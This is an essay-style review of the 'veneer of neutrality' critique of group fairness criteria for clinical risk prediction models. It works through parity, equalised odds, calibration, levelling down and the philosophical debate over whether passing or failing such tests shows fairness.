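# The "veneer of neutrality" critique of group fairness in clinical prediction

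## What the critique says and which fairness tests it targets

A clinical prediction model is a formula or machine-learning system that estimates the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a condition. Doctors use these models to decide who should have a drug or a further test, and hospitals and insurers use them to pick patients for extra-care programmes. The models learn from records of past care, which has often been unequal, so they can carry old inequalities into new decisions or make them worse. The goal at stake is usually called health equity, the absence of unfair, avoidable differences between groups in health or in the opportunity to be healthy.

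Computer scientists' standard response to this danger is called algorithmic fairness. A developer picks a statistic of the model's predictions, such as the share of sick patients that the model catches, and compares it across groups defined by race, sex or age. A group fairness criterion requires the statistic to be equal across the groups. Developers use these criteria to audit finished models and also to train models to shrink the gap. The idea comes from anti-discrimination law, and free software packages now make the calculations easy. It took hold quickly in medicine. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Duan and colleagues, 2019) found that earlier work on the fairness of clinical models had relied almost exclusively on group fairness criteria. Its examples included deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions, heart disease and health insurance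 payments.

The "veneer of neutrality" critique challenges what people infer when a model passes a group fairness test. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020), a Stanford study whose journal version appeared in 2021, contains the passage that gave the critique its name. It argues that a model can satisfy a group fairness criterion while the decisions it guides remain inequitable, and that satisfying the criterion then makes those decisions look neutral. Two of the three researchers had built fairness methods themselves and had worked on a 2019 paper that argued for one of these criteria, equalised odds, in a class of clinical tasks.

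### From a predicted risk to a treatment

Suppose a hospital wants to reduce readmissions within a month of discharge. Its developers need an outcome label, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. In one of their tasks, Pfohl and colleagues set the label Y to 1 if the patient was readmitted within thirty days of discharge and to 0 otherwise. The model takes a patient's recorded data X (diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results) and returns a predicted risk f(X) between 0 and 1. This estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of readmission given that data.

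A predicted risk has no effect until someone acts on it. The hospital sets a decision threshold T and offers the intervention to patients whose predicted risk is at or above it. This turns the model's output into a yes-or-no flag Ŷ, which equals 1 if f(X) ≥ T and 0 if not. Suppose the intervention is a series of telephone calls from a nurse and T is 10 per cent. A patient with a predicted risk of 12 per cent gets the calls and a patient at 8 per cent does not.

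People make choices at each of these points that the model's accuracy does not settle. The label may be a poor proxy for the outcome the hospital cares about. A patient who falls ill again but cannot get to a hospital counts as a success in the data, and so may one who goes to a different hospital. Setting the threshold means weighing unneeded calls against missed patients, since acting at a 10 per cent risk means accepting nine unneeded series of calls to reach one patient who would otherwise have come back. The calls may not work, or may work only for patients who can answer the phone during office hours.

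### The fairness criteria

A denotes a patient's group. Each of the four criteria that matter most in this debate requires some probability to be equal across the values of A or to match the predicted risk.

Demographic parity requires equal rates of being flagged:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a.

In the readmission example, the hospital offers nurse calls to the same share of Black and White patients, regardless of each group's readmission rate.

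Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, also known as sensitivity:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a.

Among the patients who do come back within thirty days, the model had flagged the same share of women as of men.

Equalised odds adds equal false positive rates to equal true positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

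The model identifies the same share of the women and men who return to the hospital, and it prompts needless calls to the same share of the women and men who would have stayed home.

Calibration within groups concerns the risk itself and makes no use of the threshold:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p, A = a) = p for every predicted risk p and every group a.

If a model is calibrated for both women and men, 20 per cent of the women with a predicted risk of 20 per cent come back, and so do 20 per cent of the men with that predicted risk. A weaker criterion requires only that the outcome be equally frequent in all groups at a given predicted risk. If 15 per cent of the patients with a predicted risk of 10 per cent come back in every group, the model meets the weaker criterion but fails calibration, because it understates risk by the same amount in every group.

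A hypothetical example shows how the criteria can conflict. Groups 1 and 2 have 1,000 patients each, and 100 patients in group 1 and 200 in group 2 have the condition. In both groups, a model catches 80 per cent of the ill patients and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the healthy ones, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. It fails demographic parity because it flags 170 people in group 1 (80 ill, 90 healthy) and 240 in group 2 (160 ill, 80 healthy). Among flagged patients, 47 per cent are ill in group 1, against 67 per cent in group 2. If all flagged patients have the same predicted risk, that risk cannot be right for both groups, so the model also fails calibration. Mathematicians have proved several "impossibility theorems" showing that such conflicts are generally unavoidable when a condition is more common in one group and the predictions are imperfect.

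The first three criteria also have threshold-free versions, which require the whole distribution of predicted risks to match across groups, either among all patients (demographic parity) or among patients with the same outcome (equal opportunity and equalised odds). For equalised odds, this means the groups must have identical ROC curves, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. A model that passes at a threshold of 10 per cent may fail at 15 per cent, so a hospital that changes its threshold after an audit can no longer rely on the result. The threshold-free version avoids this problem but is much harder to satisfy.

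An analyst could compute every one of these criteria from a spreadsheet with three columns: the prediction, the recorded outcome and the patient's group. Pfohl and colleagues aim their critique at this shared feature, so it covers calibration as much as the parity criteria. It also covers a family of ranking measures that they study, which track how often the model ranks an ill patient from one group above a healthy patient from the others. However, they enforced only demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, so their experiment shows the effects of enforcement only for those three criteria.

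The review *What is Fair?* (2024) covers individual and causal definitions of fairness as well as group ones. Individual fairness requires that similar patients get similar predictions. Counterfactual fairness, a causal definition, requires that a patient's prediction stay the same in a hypothetical world where that patient belonged to another group. Pfohl and colleagues do not offer either as a solution. Individual fairness depends on a value judgement about which patients count as similar. Counterfactual fairness requires a full causal account of how group membership leads to the outcome. It also assumes that a person's race could be changed while the rest of the person stayed the same, which many scholars dispute.

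### How the phrase changed its target

Pfohl and colleagues put "veneer of neutrality" in quotation marks and cite two sources for it. One is *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), a commentary in *Science* by Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of African American studies at Princeton. It responded to an audit of a commercial algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their health needs, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Benjamin placed the algorithm in a longer history that includes the open segregation of hospital patients under the Jim Crow laws. The "New Jim Code", a term from Benjamin's book of the same year, refers to automated systems that hide racial discrimination, and make it faster and deeper, "behind a veneer of technical neutrality".

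In that sentence, the veneer belongs to the automated system, not to fairness criteria. People trust software because it applies one rule to everyone and need not look at race, while the data behind it reflect decades of unequal treatment. The audit that prompted the commentary even relied on a group comparison, since the auditors found the problem by checking how sick Black and White patients were at the same risk score. Benjamin comes closer to the later critique in warning that attention to the "bias" of algorithms should not overshadow the discriminatory conditions in which institutions use them.

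The other citation is to a 2020 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, in which Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, and several co-authors propose ethical principles for regulating bias in healthcare machine learning. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2020) had already taken the decisive step of shifting suspicion from the model to the remedy in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer*, presented at a conference that February, where they wrote of the "ostensible neutrality" of algorithmic fairness solutions.

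McCradden and colleagues argue that trying to remove the effect of bias on a prediction, as fairness methods do, assumes that this effect can be quantified. But biology, prejudice, poor access to care and other social conditions together produce differences in health, often in ways that nobody can untangle. In their view, some of these differences help to predict illness and belong in the model. If a method removes them, the predictions no longer match reality, and people who see equal numbers may take them for equal outcomes. The mistake would become apparent only in the longer term, whereas clinicians have to decide at the bedside. Meanwhile, developers, and potentially the people who use the model, may come to regard it as "objective". McCradden and colleagues added that they did not want to disparage fairness methods, which they considered valuable for revealing inequalities.

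Pfohl and colleagues combined Benjamin's image of a veneer with the target of McCradden's critique. In their version, requiring a model to satisfy group fairness provides "little more than" a veneer of neutrality. They dropped the word "technical" and attributed the veneer to the test that was supposed to guard against discrimination.

An audit that finds racial bias in a commercial algorithm directly supports Benjamin's charge. It supports the later charge about fairness criteria only if the algorithm had passed a fairness test, or would have passed one, and the result had reassured people. Critics who cite Benjamin for the later charge borrow a phrase and a general suspicion, but they still need a separate argument about the criteria.

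### What the passage argues

The passage is among the recommendations at the end of the paper, after an experiment in which Pfohl and colleagues penalised models for differences between groups. They begin by arguing that health equity requires policies that directly counteract the causes of health disparities, chiefly structural racism and economic inequality. They find that the group fairness framework falls short of that aim in two ways.

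They first object that the framework covers only a model's observable properties and leaves out inequity in how the data arise and how people measure them. In the invented example above, with 100 ill patients in group 1 and 200 in group 2, suppose that doctors have diagnosed all the ill patients in group 1 but only half of those in group 2. The auditor can see only diagnoses, so cannot detect the 100 missed cases in group 2.

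| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with a recorded diagnosis | 100 | 100 |
| Patients flagged by the model | 170 | 170 |
| Flagged, among those with a diagnosis | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Flagged, among those without | 90 of 900 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Diagnosis recorded, among the flagged | 80 of 170 (47%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |
| Diagnosis recorded, among the unflagged | 20 of 830 (2.4%) | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |
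| Patients who are in fact ill | 100 | 200 |
| Ill patients flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

The model satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. If it gives flagged patients a risk of 47 per cent and everyone else 2.4 per cent, it is also calibrated within both groups. The criteria do not conflict here because underdiagnosis has made the two groups look equally healthy. Yet the model misses half of the ill patients in group 2 and only a fifth of those in group 1. The 20 undiagnosed patients it correctly flags in group 2 count as false positives. Further calculation on the same three columns would not reveal the problem; someone has to know how patients at that hospital get diagnosed.

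Pfohl and colleagues' second complaint is that group fairness lacks the "decision-theoretic and causal framing" needed to connect predictions to the interventions they trigger and to the effect on health disparities. Earlier in the paper, they describe "an erroneous conflation of model performance metrics with an accrual of benefit". A decision-theoretic analysis sets the threshold by weighing the benefit of a true positive against the harm of a false positive. A causal analysis compares a patient's outcome with and without the intervention. Error rates measure neither these benefits and harms nor the intervention's effect. Two groups could have the same sensitivity even if flagged patients in only one of them receive a treatment that works.

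They also object to the groups themselves, although this objection appears outside the passage and matters less to its argument. Treating race as one more column of data suggests that racial categories describe human variation and identify uniform populations, when they are social categories with a history. This approach also obscures people who belong to several groups at once or to none of those listed. Finally, the framework treats all attributes alike. A difference between men and women may partly reflect physiology, but the authors hold that differences by race should be read primarily as effects of racism.

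From this they conclude that constraining a model to achieve group fairness "is insufficient for, and may actively work against" the promotion of health equity. Their argument is more guarded than the phrase "veneer of neutrality" suggests. They apply that phrase to fairness requirements "in the absence of this context", that is, when nobody has connected the requirement to the origin of the data or the consequences of the decision. They also say only that such constraints may work against health equity, not how often this happens. They concede that optimising for fairness criteria can still be useful even though it is insufficient. In their view, its value depends on what the resulting intervention does for individuals and groups, and on how it affects the power structures that keep disparities in place.

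They argue that because the missing knowledge lies outside the data, developers should bring in people who have it, including patient advocacy groups and civil society organisations. This participatory design should uncover how measurement error, bias and past inequity have shaped the data and the choice of problem, and help developers reason about how the intervention will interact with those forces. If nobody can use an algorithm responsibly, the process may end in a decision not to use one. In their conclusion, they still leave room for fairness measures in monitoring and auditing, provided that the people using them can interpret the figures in terms of the intervention's impact.

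Pfohl and colleagues disagree with the literature they criticise less than the phrase "veneer of neutrality" suggests. They cite Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues (2018), in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity*, for the view that fairness techniques are still useful. But Rajkomar and colleagues also recommend a participatory process, and they warn that a system designed for efficiency may achieve it at the expense of disadvantaged people. Later official advice is similar. In *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias* (2023), an expert panel for US federal agencies asked developers and health systems to engage patients and communities and to state fairness trade-offs openly, and said that algorithmic bias is not merely a technical matter. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, built an ethics framework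 that separates fairness in a model's performance from fairness in health outcomes. Hardly anyone in this literature argues that equal error rates are enough. Researchers still disagree about how much it matters that a model passes a fairness test, and whether trying to make it pass does harm.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The passage runs together several assertions that could be true or false independently of each other.

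The insufficiency claim is that meeting a group fairness criterion does not show that the resulting decisions are equitable. One counterexample is enough to prove this, and the table above provides one. Audits of tools in use can also show that the gap between label and need, or between prediction and benefit, is wide enough in practice to hurt patients, which an invented example cannot. "Little more than a veneer" is a stronger claim, because it implies that passing a fairness test is nearly worthless as evidence of equity. A pass might make equity more probable without proving it, just as a blood test can be useful without being conclusive. The stronger claim is much harder to establish, since it requires comparing models that pass with models that fail and finding that patients fare about equally well, or equally badly, under both.

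The harm claim is that enforcing a group fairness criterion can work against health equity. The claim concerns the effects of enforcement, so a model that happens to satisfy a criterion is not evidence for or against it. One possible harm is levelling down, which achieves equality by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. If a model catches 80 of 100 ill patients in one group and 60 of 100 in another, a developer who cannot improve the second figure can still achieve equal opportunity by lowering the first to 60. The model then misses 20 more ill patients, with no benefit to either group.

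Experiments on health records can test part of this claim. In Pfohl and colleagues' experiment, penalizing differences between groups mostly made predictions worse within the groups. Worse predictions do not necessarily lead to worse health, because the harm depends on the decision threshold and the effect of the treatment. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes judging a model by its clinical impact in each subgroup, using an extended form of net benefit, a measure that weighs true positives against false positives at the decision threshold. This brings the evaluation closer to health outcomes, but it is still calculated from records and assumptions about treatment. The most direct evidence would come from trials, or from hospitals that changed a model or a policy and then tracked their patients' outcomes. Such evidence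 could also count against the claim, if a constraint brought care to people who had been missing it.

The legitimation claim is that passing a fairness test gives a model moral or institutional authority it has not earned. The word "veneer" refers mostly to this claim, which is the one the paper supports least. The paper's data come from hospital and insurance records and contain no observations of how doctors, hospital managers or regulators react to fairness scores. The claim combines an ethical judgement that the authority is unearned, which relies on the insufficiency claim, with a factual claim that people grant the authority at all. No theorem or simulation can establish the factual claim, because it concerns behaviour. The relevant evidence would be surveys of hospitals, their rules for approving models and the minutes of those decisions, regulators' requirements, or experiments that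 show clinicians the same model with and without a certificate of fairness.

Developers seem to expect fairness to increase trust in their models. *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (2023), a study of clinical models trained to satisfy equalised odds, opens with the idea that a model free of unfair discrimination fosters trust among clinicians and patients. That hope is reasonable if the trust is warranted, but we would have to study hospitals to find out whether they relax their scrutiny once a model has passed a fairness test.

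## Ethical argument: what passing a fairness test could justify

A model's authority can be "unearned" only if there is some way to earn it. When people call a decision about patients legitimate, they may mean that it is just, as when the nurse calls go to the patients who ought to get them. They may mean that it came from an acceptable procedure, as when a hospital draws lots for a scarce drug. Or they may mean that the people affected, including those who lose out, have reason to accept it. A decision can be legitimate in any of these senses without being legitimate in the others. A properly run lottery can give the drug to the patient who needs it least, and a wise doctor can choose the right patient but keep the reasoning secret, leaving nobody else a reason to trust the choice.

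### What equal statistics can supply

Group fairness criteria compare groups, but some requirements of justice are not comparative. Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, imagine a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts of the case. The judge treats all groups the same, yet the defendants can still complain that the judge ignored their rights. Patients could make a similar complaint about a pain clinic that refused strong painkillers to everyone. The clinic would satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, because no patient in any group would get the drugs.

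Fazelpour and Lipton trace the problem to what political philosophers call ideal theory. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just world and then try to bring ours closer to it. Developers do this on a small scale when they pick a statistic that would be equal across groups in a fair world, measure the gap and train the model to shrink it. But the same gap can have many causes. A readmission model may miss more patients in one group because their records lack test results, because their illness looks different, or because one ward sends them home too early. A penalty during training could close the gap in all three cases without providing the missing tests, a better understanding of the illness or a longer stay. Fazelpour and Lipton prefer non-ideal theory, which involves starting from an existing injustice, looking for its causes and working out who is responsible for changing them. Ideals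 such as parity can still serve as hypotheses about a remedy, which may turn out not to work.

Legal and political theorists draw a related distinction between formal and substantive equality, which *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) applies to algorithms. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard, based on their characteristics at the moment of decision. A university that ranks applicants only by grades and test scores achieves formal equality but reproduces the unequal schooling behind the grades. Substantive equality means ending the social hierarchies that produce such differences. Green classifies the standard fairness criteria as formal and recommends reducing both the disparities that feed into predictions and the harm to people who receive unfavorable ones. For the hospital, this could mean finding the illness that its doctors overlook and giving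 some follow-up to patients below the threshold.

Equal error rates do not guarantee an acceptable procedure, even though they sound even-handed. They describe what a procedure produced over many cases, and a very bad procedure can produce good rates. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* collects examples. One is a college admissions model that judges white applicants accurately and picks Black applicants at random. It can satisfy demographic parity and, with luck, have equal false positive rates too. Another, which Fleisher takes from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, is a bank that scores loan applicants purely by postcode in order to exclude Black applicants. If Black and white applicants from the same postcode default equally often, a given score means the same default risk for both groups, so it passes the calibration test. People usually want a procedure to use relevant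 reasons, give them some say in the rules and let them appeal. A hospital's error rates could be the same whether it offered all of this or none of it.

Parity may not give patients a reason to accept a decision. Suppose a woman got no calls and then fell ill, and the hospital tells her that the model misses no more women than men. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, calls a similar assurance about calibration "cold comfort". The woman also has an age, an income and a medical history, and the model may do badly for people who share those.

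Hu adapts another of Eva's examples to show the difficulty. A scoring system gives the same score to three equally large groups of drivers. The actual risk is 1 in 40 for young drivers with good credit, 1 in 20 for young drivers with bad credit and 3 in 80 for old drivers with bad credit. Young drivers average 3 in 80, so the score corresponds to the same risk for young and old and meets the weaker form of calibration, even though young drivers with bad credit are twice as risky as those with good credit. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every group a person belongs to. Hu argues that the problem affects any attempt to infer fairness towards an individual from a group statistic, not just from calibration.

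### The argument in steps

These examples support a general argument, which can be set out as follows.

1. Whether a model passes a group fairness test depends only on its predictions, the recorded outcomes and the patients' groups.
2. Whether a decision is just, whether the procedure is acceptable and whether patients have reason to accept the result also depend on other facts. These include how doctors came to record the outcomes, what the intervention does, who chose the threshold, and what each patient is owed regardless of how others fare.
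3. The other facts can differ between two hospitals whose predictions, outcomes and groups are identical.
4. So one hospital's decisions can be legitimate and the other's illegitimate, although both pass the same tests.

It follows that passing a test does not by itself make a decision legitimate, in any of the three senses. The first premise is true by definition, and the third needs only one possible pair of hospitals to be true, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny the second. Few philosophers do. According to Hu's summary, they have found that few of the proposed criteria might be necessary for fairness and that none are sufficient. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman and the philosopher David Gray Grant have defended criteria based on error rates, but Grant claims that equalised odds is necessary for fairness, not that it is sufficient. Fleisher does find one explicit defender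 of sufficiency, Fabian Beigang, but Beigang treats fairness conditions as sufficient for avoiding unfair discrimination, which is narrower than justice.

The step-by-step argument does not show that a pass is "little more than" a veneer, because it is compatible with Fleisher's proposal that meeting a criterion is defeasible evidence of fairness and violating it is defeasible evidence of unfairness. Whether and how much this evidence counts depends on what people know about the task and the setting. Suppose a model has equal sensitivity in two groups. An auditor can take some reassurance from this if she knows that doctors diagnose the disease equally well in both groups, but not if she knows that they miss half the cases in one.

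### Failing a test: the coins and the rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that for ten of the eleven criteria the paper examines, failing the criterion does not prove that an algorithm is unfair. In the paper's invented case, each person gets a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to room A or room B. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the risk score and predicts heads if that number is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to predict as well. For simplicity, Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

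| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People and the labels on their coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

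The algorithm fails demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, although heads are equally common in both rooms. It fails because room B happens to hold the hard cases, people whose coins are close to fifty-fifty. Since nobody has treated anyone unfairly, Hedden concludes that none of the failed criteria is necessary for fairness. Calibration within groups is the only criterion not ruled out, and Hedden thinks it is probably not sufficient. Hedden also separates predictions from decisions. If a fair algorithm leads to unjust results, the fault may lie in background social conditions or in how people act on the predictions, and the best remedy may be to change those rather than the algorithm.

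The best-developed objection is that medical risks are unlike the labels on coins in Hedden's example. *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) points out that each label describes that person's own coin, whereas nearly all real models predict what one person will do from what other people did. To estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers follow a thousand other 50-year-olds, because they cannot run that patient's next ten years a thousand times. The paper holds that judging people by the record of others is to some degree wrong, because it fails to treat them as individuals, though good enough consequences can outweigh the wrong. For them to do so, the harm of mistakes might have to fall proportionately on different groups, and equalised odds might secure this. The paper claims only that Hedden has not ruled out this role for equalised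 odds.

Fleisher responds by changing the example so that the coins come from factory runs, all coins in a run have the same bias, and the labels record how other coins from the run have landed. Society has also decided to use these coins in a lottery for some scarce good. The predictions now rest on other people's coins and have important consequences, but the case still looks fair. This seems to me a good answer to the claim that Hedden's result holds only for predictions from a person's own data. It does less to answer the worry behind that claim, because patients who look alike in a hospital database do not all have the same risk, as coins from one run have the same bias.

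Calibration also has counterexamples. In one of Fleisher's, a city has to decide which houses need their lead paint removed. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint. Missing a house may mean a child is poisoned, and removal costs relatively little, so the city gives every house the top score. Among houses with that score, those owned by Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint than those owned by white homeowners. The score therefore fails even the weaker form of calibration, yet no one has a reasonable complaint. If this is right, no statistical criterion, including calibration, is strictly necessary for fairness.

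These results give the "veneer" critique mixed support. They concern failing a test, while the critique is mostly about passing one. They also weaken a kind of evidence that critics of medical algorithms often rely on, which is that a model failed a test. But the coin example does bear on the harm claim. If a regulator demands equal opportunity, the developer can comply by lowering room A's true positive rate from 9 in 10 to room B's 6 in 10. The algorithm then has to predict tails for four people in room A whose coins are labelled 0.75. Three of those four coins will land heads, so wrong predictions in room A rise from four to six, and nobody in room B benefits.

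### Levelling down

That outcome is a case of levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many current fairness measures produce it, either by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst. The paper attributes this to what developers choose to measure. If fairness depends only on how performance is distributed between groups, a loss for the better-served group counts as progress just as a gain for the other does. The paper calls this "strict egalitarianism by default", because developers seldom set out to defend it. It also defeats the purpose of the field, which was to improve things for disadvantaged groups.

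Philosophers have long raised the same objection to egalitarianism in general. If equality is good in itself, then in a world where some people are blind, blinding everyone else would be an improvement in one way. Most people find that absurd. Egalitarians usually accept that equality would improve, but reply that it is one value among several, so a change that harms some people and helps no one can be better for equality and much worse overall. This reply saves egalitarianism, but it does not defend a developer who looks only at the gap, because that developer has left out the other values.

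An egalitarian can also argue that levelling down sometimes has good effects. If a hospital withholds a tool from everyone until it works for everyone, the patients it would already serve well have a reason to press for improvement. Equal treatment may also matter to people's standing in a society with a history of segregated wards. Such arguments could justify a loss of accuracy in a particular case, but only if someone makes them for that case and shows that the good effects occur. Mittelstadt and colleagues find that the field does not currently do the measurement, reporting or analysis needed for this.

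A model can satisfy a fairness criterion without levelling down, and some fairness goals rule levelling down out. Hoche and colleagues contrast the egalitarian goal of minimising the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups with a "maximin" goal, which picks whatever is best for the worst-served group. Suppose a developer has three models to choose from. The first catches 80 per cent of ill patients in group 1 and 60 per cent in group 2, the second catches 60 per cent in both, and the third catches 74 per cent in group 1 and 66 per cent in group 2. A developer who describes their aim as fairness would pick the second model if they wanted to minimise the gap and the third if they followed maximin.

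The objection also has less force when the hospital is rationing something. If nurses can call only 200 patients, flagging fewer people in group 1 frees places for people in group 2. Group 1's loss then benefits other patients, and whether that transfer is fair is an ordinary question of distributive justice.

### Choosing a criterion for a reason

Defenders of group criteria start from that question. In a 2018 paper that both critics and defenders cite, Rajkomar and colleagues linked fairness techniques to principles of distributive justice. They considered equal patient outcomes, equal model performance and equal allocation of resources. Equal performance corresponds to criteria such as equal opportunity, and equal allocation corresponds to demographic parity, but none of the group criteria corresponds to equal patient outcomes.

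A more systematic defence comes from Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, who give a procedure for working out which criterion a situation calls for. The developer first names the benefit U that the decision hands out, then the groups A, and then the justifier J, which is whatever morally justifies giving some people more of the benefit than others. Need, merit and responsibility are possible justifiers. Fairness then requires that people with an equal claim can expect an equal benefit, whatever their group:

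E(U | A = a, J = j) is the same for every group a.

Different answers lead to different criteria. Suppose the benefit is the nurse calls. If nothing justifies giving them to one patient over another, the formula becomes demographic parity. If the justifier is whether the patient would be readmitted, it becomes equalised odds. If only patients who would be readmitted have a claim to the calls, it becomes equal opportunity.

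This procedure answers the complaint that developers choose criteria arbitrarily. A hospital that can defend its choice of benefit and justifier can use a passed test to argue for its decisions, and that argument fails if the error rates turn out to be unequal. But the formula becomes equal opportunity only if the recorded label stands for the patient's need and the flag stands for the benefit. If doctors overlook illness in one group, or if the calls help only patients who can answer the phone, one of those assumptions is false. Baumann and Heitz note that when the benefit is related neither to the decision nor to the predicted outcome, none of the group criteria they consider is morally appropriate.

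Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, defend fairness criteria for only some medical decisions. They call a prediction polar if one end of the scale is always better for the person. Patients who want a donated organ, an intensive care bed or a place in a disease management programme would all rather rank high, while parents whom a hospital screens for child abuse would all rather rank low. In these cases people have competing claims, and fairness is a way of settling them. A patient deciding whether to take a statin instead benefits most from an accurate score, whether high or low, and the doctor wants the same thing. For such non-polar decisions, Paulus and Kent think it is enough for the model to be unbiased, meaning that flaws in its design, labels or data do not make it work worse for some groups.

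The distinction applies to uses of a model, not to the model itself. Doctors use the same equation for kidney function to set drug doses, which is non-polar, and to place patients on transplant lists, which is polar. A fairness certificate for the equation would be of little use unless it specified the decision it covered. The nurse calls are polar if there are too few nurses, but would not be if every patient who could benefit got them.

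Paulus and Kent agree with the critics on much. They conclude from the impossibility theorems that outcome-based fairness measures have "limited validity, authority and usefulness", and they say that recognising a biased label requires outside knowledge of how the data were collected. They also distinguish two aims of anti-discrimination law. Anticlassification aims to stop decision-makers from treating individuals differently because of race or sex, while antisubordination aims to reduce inequality of status between groups. A hospital can achieve either aim without the other, and no statistic can determine how much inequality between groups a fair society should tolerate.

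Paulus and Kent disagree with the critics about how formal criteria affect public argument. They say that giving the decision back to a human obscures the problem of unfairness without solving it. A doctor who chooses patients by instinct may make the same trade-offs between groups as a model does, but no one can inspect them. Once a hospital has written down its criterion, people can see what it gave up and object. This is a serious reply to the veneer critique because it suggests that a formal test can expose a value judgement as well as hide one. The reply depends on hospitals publishing the choice and the reasons for it, not just the result.

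### Breaking parity to help disadvantaged patients

Fairness can also be defended without requiring it of the model. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) argue that hospitals may use "affirmative algorithms", which work better for disadvantaged patients than for others. Their example is a model by Pierson and colleagues that estimates knee pain from X-rays. Doctors usually grade such X-rays on a scale that, according to Grote and Keeling, researchers developed in a white British population in the 1960s. The scale explains little of the extra pain that Black and poorer patients report. Pierson and colleagues' model, trained on a more diverse group of American patients, a fifth of them Black, explained much more of it. Grote and Keeling then assume, for the sake of argument, that the model is more accurate for Black patients than for white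 ones.

Grote and Keeling argue that a model can fail the usual fairness tests without giving patients a complaint, because patients have a complaint only if the final decision is unfair, and a clinician makes that decision with the model's help. In their example, the clinician is right for 70 per cent of Black patients and 90 per cent of white patients, while the model is right for 90 and 70 per cent respectively. If the clinician's and the model's pain scores are averaged, Grote and Keeling expect 80 per cent accuracy for both groups, though averaging two scores does not in general average their accuracies. Using the model for Black patients and the clinician for white patients would give 90 per cent for both groups, but they reject this as degrading. They prefer that the clinician defer to the model when the clinician is unsure and the model is confident. This could also reach 90 per cent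 for both groups, provided that the confidence of each is a good guide to its accuracy.

The reverse argument supports the critique, because a model with equal error rates can lead to unequal decisions if people respond to it differently for different groups. Grote and Keeling cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which online participants judged criminal defendants with the help of a risk score. When participants departed from the score, they tended to raise the estimated risk for Black defendants and lower it for white ones. Grote and Keeling knew of no similar study in healthcare, but thought the same could happen there.

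Unlike Pfohl and colleagues, Grote and Keeling still measure fairness by parity, but they apply it to the diagnosis instead of the model's output. A diagnosis is closer to the patient's health than a risk score is, but it is not the same thing. Grote and Keeling acknowledge that if the extra pain comes from stress or heavy work and not from the knee, more accurate pain scores could lead to operations that do more harm than good. They therefore want evidence from field trials before hospitals use such a model to reduce disparities. Hoche and colleagues are warier of affirmative algorithms and hold that differences in performance need ethical scrutiny even when they favour disadvantaged patients. The disagreement is fairly small, since Grote and Keeling accept the imbalance only where the final decisions are fair.

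Accuracy can be a doubtful standard because it is measured against people's judgments, which may be wrong. In the United States, doctors are much more likely to diagnose schizophrenia in Black patients with symptoms of a mood disorder than in white patients with similar symptoms. A model trained on those diagnoses would repeat them, and no blood test or scan exists to correct it. Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, conclude that medicine should judge these tools by whether they help patients get better. Pfohl and colleagues want something similar, but Starke and colleagues argue from the philosophy of science rather than from a theory of racial justice.

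### What argument alone can settle

The insufficiency claim needs no further evidence, but it does not imply the stronger claim that passing a fairness test is nearly worthless. How much a pass is worth depends on how good the labels are and how well the treatment works at a given hospital, which philosophical argument cannot establish.

Argument is also enough to establish the cautious harm claim, because the coins and the three models show that enforcing a criterion can do harm. They do not show how often developers level down in practice, or whether the lost accuracy damages anyone's health. They also do not rule out the opposite result in rationing, where enforcing a criterion could move places to patients in greater need.

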